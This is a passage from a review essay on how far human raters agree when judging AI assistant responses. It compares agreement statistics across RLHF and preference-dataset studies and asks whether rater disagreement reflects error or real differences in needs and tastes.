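By contrast, Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found near-perfect agreement. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and their median length was 77 characters. Many were probably plainly right or plainly wrong, and a wide spread in quality raises the correlation between raters. That may not fully explain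 the result, because even if the answers' true quality had a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.967 would require the raters' errors to have a standard deviation of only about 5.5 points, on questions that included writing and reasoning. Tiwari does not describe the raters, and the result is a poor guide to agreement about the long, competent answers of current assistants.

| Study | Year | Raters | Format | Statistic | Value |
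|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Researcher and freelance worker | Best of several summaries | Percent agreement | 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Contractors | Two summaries, ties excluded | Percent agreement | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Researchers | Two summaries, ties excluded | Percent agreement | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Screened contractors | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Percent agreement | 72.6% |
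| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Unscreened contractors | Ranking of responses | Percent agreement | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Researchers and crowd workers | Two responses, no ties | Percent agreement | About 63% |
| Touvron and colleagues | 2023 | Three per comparison | Two responses, seven-point scale | Gwet's AC2 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2023 | Mostly graduate students | Two responses, ties included | Percent agreement | 63% |
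| Zheng and colleagues | 2023 | Mostly graduate students | Two responses, ties excluded | Percent agreement | 81% |
| Gooding and colleagues | 2023 | Six trained raters | Best of five summaries | Mean kappa | 0.59 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | 33 trained students | Single scores, 1 to 5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.48 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | 33 trained students | Two responses, five-point scale | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.43 |
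| Patwardhan and colleagues | 2025 | Experts in 44 occupations | Ranking of work samples, ties allowed | Agreement with half credit for ties | 70.8% |
| *PRBench* | 2025 | Two professional experts | Criterion met or not | Cohen's kappa | 0.589 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 2026 | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Criterion met or not | Cases without a split | 77.5% |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | 2026 | Human raters | Single scores, 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation, one rater | 0.49–0.55 |
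| Ma and colleagues | 2026 | Two researchers | Ranking of four proposals, ties allowed | Exact agreement | 44% |
| Tiwari | 2026 | Nine raters | Single scores, 0 to 100 | Mean pairwise correlation | 0.967 |

### Why the figures do not share a scale

The treatment of ties alone can change an agreement figure by almost twenty percentage points. Agreement on MT-Bench is 63% with ties included and 81% without them. Random voters would agree 33% of the time with three options and 50% with two. Correcting for chance gives about 0.44 and 0.62, and a gap remains because the higher figure excludes votes from people who saw no clear winner. Similarly, the verdicts that Ma and colleagues collected show 44% agreement if only exact matches count, and 90% if everything except a contradiction counts.

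With the half credit in GDPval, two graders who picked a win, a loss or a tie at random would score 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less applicable because the grades are ordered, although both have versions for ordered grades. With the same half credit, chance-corrected agreement could be at most 0.42, because the disagreement expected by chance cannot exceed 0.5 and the observed disagreement was 0.292. The physicians' 77.5% agreement is higher, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time and would therefore agree on 65% of cases by chance. Their kappa is about 0.37, so it is not clear that they agreed more than the GDPval graders.

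When one label dominates, the choice of statistic can decide whether agreement looks high or low. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five raters checked an AI judge's verdicts on 254 criteria, and 97.5% of their marks were "reasonable". The paper reports an AC1 of 0.95 as a sign of high agreement. However, Fleiss' kappa for these counts is between 0.02 and 0.07. *LiveMedBench* (2026) justifies AC1 by the prevalence effect, which it calls the "Kappa Paradox": kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. In this case, though, the low kappa is useful because it reflects that the raters almost never objected to the same verdict, with the 32 "unreasonable" marks falling on 29 different criteria.

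Some reliability figures describe the average of several raters' scores. Tiwari also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the average score of all nine raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this corresponds to a single-rater reliability of 0.967. But even if single-rater reliability were only 0.50, the average score of nine raters would have a reliability of 0.90.

Later papers can overlook these distinctions. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites MT-Bench for a noise rate of 19–37% among crowd workers. These figures appear to come from subtracting MT-Bench's agreement rates of 81% and 63% from 100%, but its raters were mostly graduate students. The 37% figure counts it as an error when one rater chooses a tie and the other prefers one answer. The 19% figure is the rate at which two raters disagree,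 which implies that each is wrong on between 11% and 19% of pairs if their errors are independent.

### Single scores against paired choices

Developers often prefer comparisons to scores because they expect people to find them easier. Gao and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that choosing between two items is less demanding for raters. But an easier task doesn't necessarily produce more agreement, and Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether it does.

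After an hour of training, thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged 720 items from Anthropic's data, each with a conversation and two possible responses. Half the items came from the helpfulness part of the data and half from the harmlessness part. Two students judged each item. They judged the same items in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response or neither, and if they chose one, they recorded whether it was a little or much better. The students were asked about "quality", which was deliberately left undefined, so they had to rely on their own ideas of a good response.

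Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the paired choices, so pairing brought no gain. These values describe different scales, but the conclusion was the same when Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each student's scores into a preference between the responses. Two students then agreed exactly in 54% of cases with scores and 59% with pairs, and the weighted kappas were 0.38 and 0.40. They preferred opposite responses in 14% of cases with scores and 19% with pairs.

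Kappa rose to 0.70 for scores and 0.72 for pairs after the researchers removed items on which two students differed by three or four points. Removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement, but the researchers saw the increase as evidence of good data.

The format also changed individual students' choices. A student's preference in one format matched their preference in the other only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed on pairs. The correlation between the two formats, counting both direction and strength of preference, was 0.55. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but their raters scored and compared the responses within one task, under detailed guidelines.

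The students mostly disagreed about different items in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets, and the sizes of the disagreements had a correlation of only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Chance could also explain part of the change. With two raters per item, one slip can create a gap of three points, and slips would fall on different items the second time even if the format stayed the same. If the large gaps were entirely random, the overlap would be roughly 0.10 to 0.15, so some items do seem to be harder in both formats. A second round in the same format would have shown how much of the change was due to the format.

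Combining the formats barely raised agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45 for all four verdicts on each item, compared with 0.44 for the two paired verdicts alone.

### What moves the figures

Raters agree less when responses are close in quality, and this is the most consistent influence on agreement. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. Llama 2's raters agreed least when comparing evenly matched models, such as its largest version and ChatGPT. GDPval's graders agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's. Physicians also disagreed most about borderline responses, but this is partly a result of how the responses were classified, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the physicians'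 own marks to decide which ones were borderline.

In RLHF, both responses often come from the model being trained, which makes them hard to compare. Bai and colleagues expected the best responses to become harder to identify as quality improved. Agreement may therefore fall as assistants get better, even if raters work just as carefully. A developer could raise agreement by choosing pairs with obvious differences, but *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cautions that a model may learn only superficial things from such pairs.

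The way ties are counted affects measured agreement most when many pairs are close. The students in the paired format named no winner in 20% of their verdicts. Counting "neither" as agreeing with any other answer would raise their agreement from 59% to 81%.

Expertise affects agreement less than one might expect. The rows of the table are not a fair test of this, because experts usually judge harder material than crowd workers do. The closest to a fair test comes from a subset of summaries in OpenAI's study, where the researchers agreed with each other no more often than with the raters they had trained. Borgohain and Mariathas found no gain in agreement when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but this is weak evidence because they had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received. Agreement does not measure accuracy, so experts may still be right more often than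 other raters.

Rating format can affect agreement even among practised raters. When the six raters at Google moved from picking the best of five summaries to ranking several, their mean kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46. They were also using new software, and kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that preferences inferred from scores differ significantly from those inferred from rankings.

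Raters also agree more when they have something definite to check. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters agreed most on image generation, the only task with an external target, and less on two open-ended tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five finance experts agreed more about relevance and factual accuracy than about clarity and completeness, although all the agreement values were below the usual thresholds.

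Raters also disagree more when a prompt leaves out information. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which only the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can agree that a good answer should admit medical uncertainty, but they may make different assumptions about a missing patient detail. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

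## The view that disagreement is rater error

Some disagreement between raters comes from mistakes. A rater may skim a long answer and miss a false claim, or two raters may read the same instruction differently or know too little chemistry to tell which explanation is right. On the rater-error view, mistakes like these cause most disagreement. Proponents hold that one response in each pair is better, at least under a given set of instructions, and that raters with clear guidelines, enough time and the right knowledge would usually identify it. They therefore treat a low kappa as a sign of faulty data collection, which a developer can fix by rewriting the guidelines, replacing careless raters and dropping items that remain contested.

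If disagreement is rater error, these repairs should raise agreement and improve models trained on the repaired data. NVIDIA made such repairs in its HelpSteer datasets, released between 2023 and 2025, and published agreement figures from before and after.

### Clearer guidelines and screened raters

Under the guidelines that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published in *HelpSteer2*, raters should score a response that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. Without this rule, a rater who values an attempt at the task might prefer an invented exchange rate to an admission that the assistant can't look up today's rate. Raters may also assume that the conversation will continue, so a clarifying question can be the best response. During data collection, NVIDIA and its vendor Scale AI clarified further cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

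Guidelines can also make raters agree by giving them a convention to follow. In one worked example, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No?". The answer "No" gets the top helpfulness score of 4, while a full sentence with the same correct answer gets a 3. Raters who have studied the example will agree on such cases, whether or not users mind the longer answer.

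Even precise criteria leave some disagreement. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged responses against a written criterion specific to each comparison. The team removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too narrow, and another 15% because the students could not agree. *Omni-Reward* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. In *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean in-car assistants, kappa was at least 0.4 on most of the 13 criteria, but raters agreed less about whether a response was concise.

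Developers also screen the raters. For the first dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people in the United States passed preliminary assignments that included English tests, then took a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes another preference dataset, for which 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. The developers also asked raters to explain their choices in writing and audited the explanations. They removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. During the main collection, they could remove raters for copying text or for suspected use of AI tools.

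These checks detect carelessness without comparing one rater's preferences with another's. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI also removed ratings from people who consistently had low agreement with others. That rule excludes careful raters with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

### How HelpSteer2 reached 0.791

About 1,000 people took part in HelpSteer2, and at least three scored each response from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per response. Each rater scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, because Wang and colleagues had found that this made the scores better calibrated.

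They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After removing wide spreads | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Between the first two stages, the team clarified the guidelines, Scale AI reviewed each rating at least twice and removed untrusted raters, and only the three closest of up to five ratings per response were kept. The last step removed prompts where the three remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than two points, which were about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, Scale AI and the team excluded about half of all ratings.

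The rise in kappa from 0.465 to 0.706 therefore reflects both better rating and selection, and there is no separate figure for each. The table's other columns give some evidence of their separate effects. Selecting items by their helpfulness scores in the last step raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. The earlier improvements raised kappa for verbosity by 0.19. If the team also used helpfulness to pick the three closest ratings, that choice would have done little for verbosity, and much of the 0.19 must have come from clearer guidelines or the removal of poor raters. This supports the rater-error view, although removing people who disagree with others is itself a form of selection.

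Disagreement about coherence is harder to explain by rater error alone. The same people scored it under the same reviews, yet kappa ended at 0.428. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so most responses were near the top of the scale, which left little variation for the raters to agree on.

Wang and colleagues treated only some disagreement as error. They kept responses whose ratings differed by up to two points, partly because some differences could reflect "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" instead of misunderstanding. A response could therefore stay in the dataset even if one rater gave it a 4, for "extremely helpful", and another gave it a 2, for missing the overall goal of the request.

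### Higher kappa from the same judgments

HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement without any rater changing a verdict. In the same tasks that produced the HelpSteer2 scores, raters compared pairs of responses on a scale from −3 to +3. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw verdicts. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept the three closest verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs with a spread above two points. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero.

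If five raters give a pair of responses the verdicts −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2, the dataset keeps only the three closest, +1, +2 and +2. It therefore records a clear win for Response 2 with near-perfect agreement, even though two of the five raters preferred Response 1. Discarding those two verdicts raises kappa whether the raters misread the prompt or wanted something different from the response. The label becomes less noisy if they misread the prompt, but otherwise the dataset loses the evidence that raters wanted different things.

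The raw figure of 0.489 is also close to the 0.465 at the start of the HelpSteer2 collection, although both sets of judgments came from the same project. The questions differed, so this is only a hint that selection may account for much of the rise in the published HelpSteer2 figures.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the latest dataset in the series, has a kappa of 0.890. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared responses to over 40,000 prompts, with three to five people judging each pair. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. The team removed any pair that even one rater had marked "Neither response is valid", then kept the three closest verdicts on each remaining pair and dropped pairs whose verdicts were far apart, as before. The team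 said these pairs were either too subjective or had features that some raters had missed.

The 0.890 therefore describes the judgments that remained after filtering. Wang and colleagues attribute it to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering together. They compare it with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but that figure excludes zero-average pairs, which the 0.890 includes. With those pairs included, the HelpSteer2-Preference figure is 0.843, so the improvement is larger than it looks.

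Some of the differences in kappa within HelpSteer3-Preference come from how strongly raters expressed their preferences. Kappa was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. Raters of general prompts more often called a response "better" or "much better", and their overall preferences had a variance of 4.2, compared with 2.9 for multilingual prompts. By the variance formula for weighted kappa, the error variance was nearly the same in both groups, a little under 0.5, so the lower multilingual kappa is not a sign of more error. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts, while a different vendor managed the multilingual raters. Easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference in how strongly raters expressed their preferences.

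### Whether the cleaner data trained better models

Rater agreement matters to developers mainly because they train models on the ratings. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting point, Meta's Llama 3 70B, on four datasets, including Open Assistant, a public dataset built by volunteers. They tested the models on RewardBench, whose Chat-Hard category measures how well a reward model can tell a great response from a good one.

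| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets (not in overall score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| First HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |

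HelpSteer2 has only 10,681 pairs, while Anthropic's dataset has more than 160,000 comparisons. Models trained on the larger dataset did slightly better on easy chat comparisons, but models trained on HelpSteer2 had their largest advantage where the differences between responses were subtle. The rater-error view predicts this pattern, because noisy labels should do the most damage there.

However, the datasets differed in much more than agreement. The first HelpSteer is the closest comparison, because the same vendor collected the same five scores. Its prompts came from Scale AI and from templates, and many included long reference texts, whereas more than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ChatGPT users who had shared their conversations. A single 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses in the first dataset. HelpSteer2's responses came from several generations of NVIDIA models,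 an outside model and human writers. They were three times as long on average, and their helpfulness scores varied more. A reward model can learn more from varied responses even if the labels are equally noisy.

The comparison with Anthropic's data has other problems. Anthropic's raters chose the better response, whereas HelpSteer2's raters gave each response five scores. The NVIDIA team searched for the best weights for combining the model's five predicted scores into one reward, and chose a negative weight for verbosity. A model trained on winners and losers has a single output, so it has no such weights to tune. The label format itself probably explains little of the gap, since a model trained on winner-and-loser labels from HelpSteer2-Preference later scored 91.5 on RewardBench, though it was built on a stronger starting model.

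The result also depends on the benchmark. HelpSteer2 came last on Prior Sets, a group of older human preference datasets shown in the last column of the table. Wang and colleagues left Prior Sets out of the overall score, arguing that it favours models trained on data from the same sources and probably contains many labelling errors. The first argument could explain why Anthropic's data, one of those sources, scored higher than HelpSteer2, but not why the first HelpSteer also scored slightly higher. The differences are small, at most 2.3 points, but HelpSteer2's large advantage did not extend to predicting the choices of other groups of raters. By 2025 NVIDIA's researchers had themselves stopped using RewardBench, partly because features such as the formatting of correct mathematical answers could reveal the right choice.

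### Filtering tested on the same pairs

A better test keeps the prompts and responses fixed and varies only the filtering. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report one in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes how Meta develops its AI characters for Instagram and other apps. For each pair of responses, three people independently judged which was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs with a unanimous verdict, every vote, including conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen vote per pair.

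Filtering the training data changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on a test set of unanimous pairs. Reward models that score each response separately reached 70.9% when trained on the unanimous data, 70.6% when trained on every vote and 71.0% when trained on one random vote. Models that read both responses together reached 72.9%, 72.1% and 72.5%. Both types had scored about 67% before this training.

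Filtering the test data mattered far more. When each test label was a single random vote, the first type of model scored 59.0% before training and between 58.9% and 60.2% after it, so the improvement almost disappeared. Nie and colleagues concluded that contested labels can train a useful reward model but are too noisy to measure progress.

The result weakens the case for dropping every contested pair, but it doesn't refute the rater-error view. The unanimous version was smaller, so its cleaner labels may have made up for the lost data. The raters were also judging how engaging a character was rather than how helpful an assistant was. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

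A developer can try to work out which raters to trust instead of discarding contested pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a guess at the correct verdicts, estimates how often each rater gets them right, gives reliable raters more weight, and repeats until the estimates settle. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and prefers Response 1, while two others are each right 60% of the time and prefer Response 2. If Response 1 is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If Response 2 is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both responses were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds are now four to one for Response 1, even though two of the three raters preferred Response 2.

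The method drops pairs that look like ties under this calculation and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable raters agree. Huang and colleagues tested it on helpfulness labels from MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 raters, by tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO. The tuned model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% with ordinary voting to 38.3%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Giving contested pairs less weight without estimating the raters' reliability brought no clear gain, with scores of 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 42.5% on Arena-Hard. Dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about gave 36.1% and 45.2%.

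This suggests that knowing who is reliable helps more than knowing which pairs are contested. But the method has no correct answers to check against, so it infers reliability from agreement with other raters, and a careful rater with unusual preferences can receive a low score. The gains also varied, and with a second starting model, Qwen2.5, the Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

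Huang and colleagues also saw gains on a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps the raters' disagreements, but this is weaker evidence about careless raters. The data do not identify individuals, so the method treated everyone in the same position in each item's list of ratings as one person, which reduced about 1,000 people to six. The fourth and fifth HelpSteer2 raters joined only when the first three disagreed widely. If the list follows the order in which people rated, the estimated reliability of the later positions partly reflects harder items.

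### Removing and reversing suspect labels

If a label is wrong, reversing it should work better than deleting it. Yeh and Li (2025) tested both treatments in *Clean First, Align Later*, which compares 13 automated methods for cleaning preference data. The methods used language models, reward models or simple statistics to identify suspect pairs. Yeh and Li then tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

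On HelpSteer2, eight of the 13 methods lowered the average score, including all five that reversed labels. The best method removed pairs when a majority vote of six public reward models went against the label. It raised the average score from 6.51 to 6.83 on HelpSteer2 and from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The rater-error view would predict this larger gain on the less carefully filtered dataset.

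Removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected should eliminate the most certain errors, but on HelpSteer2 it lowered the score to 5.21, which fits the rater-error view less well. Either the scores vary a lot between training runs, or the reward models and the raters disagree for reasons other than rater error. Using one reward model to grade data cleaned by six others also favours labels that match preferences common to reward models.

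Reversing labels worked better in a much larger project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Human raters first checked a small set under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. For most of the collection, the team compared existing labels with reward models' predictions and language models' judgments, and kept 26 million pairs. The best reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6.

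If the discarded labels had been random, reversing them would not have helped, so many were probably wrong. But they are little evidence about human raters, because Liu and colleagues put all the originally human-labelled pairs into the smaller pool for the first stage, and the tens of millions of pairs in the second stage had labels from other sources. In an earlier run with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs had not improved on the initial model.

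A smaller experiment in the same project tests human error more directly. The same raters curated three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, and each set was used to retrain a reward model that had averaged 71.0. The model gained 0.4 points when the raters saw only the conversation and the two responses. It gained 1.1 when they also saw a description of the task, the qualities a good response should have and guidelines written for that pair, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which added search engines and language models for checking facts and code.

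The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is well beyond that range. Because the raters were the same, the improvement must have come from what they could look up and how they worked. This is strong evidence that raters make avoidable mistakes, and that fixing those mistakes improves reward models. It applies most clearly to responses with facts or code to check, since several of the seven benchmarks reward correct answers. For the photosynthesis pair, where both responses are correct, a rater could not use a search engine to find out how much detail the reader wants.

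## The view that disagreement reflects different needs and tastes

A student revising for an exam may want a long answer about photosynthesis, while someone who is just curious may want a short one. Raters who imagine different readers, or follow their own tastes, can vote differently without anyone making a mistake. On this view, a split vote is evidence that people want different things.

More information about the user can settle a disagreement that comes from different needs. If the prompt had mentioned an exam, most raters would probably have chosen the long answer. Consistent with this, the HealthBench physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when a prompt left out context. More information would not settle a disagreement that comes from different tastes, where two people with the same purpose like different answers.

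This view is older than AI assistants. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made the general case in 2015 in *Truth Is a Lie*, an article about human labelling of data. They rejected the assumption that every item has one correct label, and argued that disagreement can reveal ambiguity and real differences in interpretation. If this applies to helpfulness ratings, raters should split mainly over features on which preferences plausibly differ, such as length, and a model tuned to one person's ratings should please that person more than a model tuned to everyone's.

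### Divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Public preference datasets used to include only one label per pair, which made split votes impossible to study. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual ratings behind two of these datasets. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 10,000 pairs. Four people judged each pair, calling one response slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. For HelpSteer2, the team used all the ratings on about 12,000 pairs, including those NVIDIA had discarded. They inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the two helpfulness scores, counting one point as a slight preference and anything more as a significant one.

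Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had reported 0.465 for single helpfulness scores before filtering. Subtracting one response's score from another's lowers reliability, because the difference contains the errors in both scores but loses whatever quality the two responses share.

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

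These shares alone are not evidence against rater error, because with four raters a single mistake is enough to divide the vote. If every pair had a correct answer, nobody chose a tie, and each rater got a random 11.5% of pairs wrong, the four raters would still disagree on 39% of pairs.

Firm, opposite verdicts are harder to explain as errors on pairs of similar quality. In 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs (12%), at least one rater found the first response significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better. Still, a rater who missed a serious mistake in a response could give a firm verdict.

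### Ten causes of divided votes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from each dataset that had divided the raters and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Several causes could apply to one pair.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other waits for a command | 20% | 22% |
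| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or text under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of *Jabberwocky* | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
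| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, one refuses | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | Two ways of challenging a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | Two unsuitable algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research had found that raters prefer longer responses on average, but they often disagree about how much detail a question deserves. Zhang and colleagues concluded that individual preferences cause most disagreement, because factors such as length, complexity or how raters interpreted an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of cases.

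The percentages are approximate. Three of the researchers tested the list of causes by labelling 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The shares in each column add up to just over 160%, so divided pairs had an average of just over 1.6 causes each, and the table does not show which one decided a vote. With 100 pairs, a share of 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

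A more serious problem is that the list describes only the responses, so it cannot show whether a rater was careless. The last row covers false or broken responses, which raters may miss or judge more or less harshly, but it does not estimate how often raters made mistakes. If a rater skimmed the two necklace answers and clicked the wrong one, an analyst would see that one had 356 words and the other 53, and would record the cause as verbosity. Many pairs on which raters agree also contain one longer response, so verbosity explains disagreement only to the extent that it is more common in pairs on which raters disagree.

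The table therefore shows that most divided pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but it doesn't show how many raters disagreed for that reason.

### How reward models score divided pairs

If raters split because they want different things, a reward model should give the two responses closer scores when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every vote. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. A value of 0.50 would mean no preference.

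| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Divided, with strong views on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence overall but did not help them distinguish the two kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, the models were only slightly less confident on pairs where raters disagreed.

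The models gave lower probabilities to ties, so they could often detect responses of similar quality. They gave divided pairs probabilities closer to those for clear wins. This suggests that the responses in divided pairs differ visibly, perhaps in length or format, and that the models had learned to score one kind of response higher. The result fits the taste view better than it fits raters guessing between near-equal responses. It also fits one kind of rater error, in which only some raters catch a mistake in a polished response.

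An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish raters who are indifferent between two responses from raters who are split into opposing groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a mean and a spread for each response's reward. The model treats each rater's judgment as a comparison of two rewards, one drawn from each response's distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

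Suppose both photosynthesis responses have the same mean and the draws are independent. If each response has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will call a tie. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts only 14% ties, with 30% of raters strongly preferring each response.

To test whether the predicted spread was informative, the researchers used it to identify pairs that drew strong views on both sides. They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

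When a small gap between two responses' scores was taken as a sign of disagreement, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 at detecting it, which is worse than chance. The mean-and-spread model reached 0.615 on MultiPref, against 0.458 for the ordinary model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 had the best result, 0.648. Both are gains of about 0.16. The mean-and-spread model also predicted individual votes as accurately as ordinary models, at 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2.

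Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text, so it can't come only from random mistakes. But an AUROC of 0.648 means that the method ranks a divided pair below an agreed one about 35% of the time. Raters also make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones, so disagreement would be somewhat predictable even if it came only from rater error.

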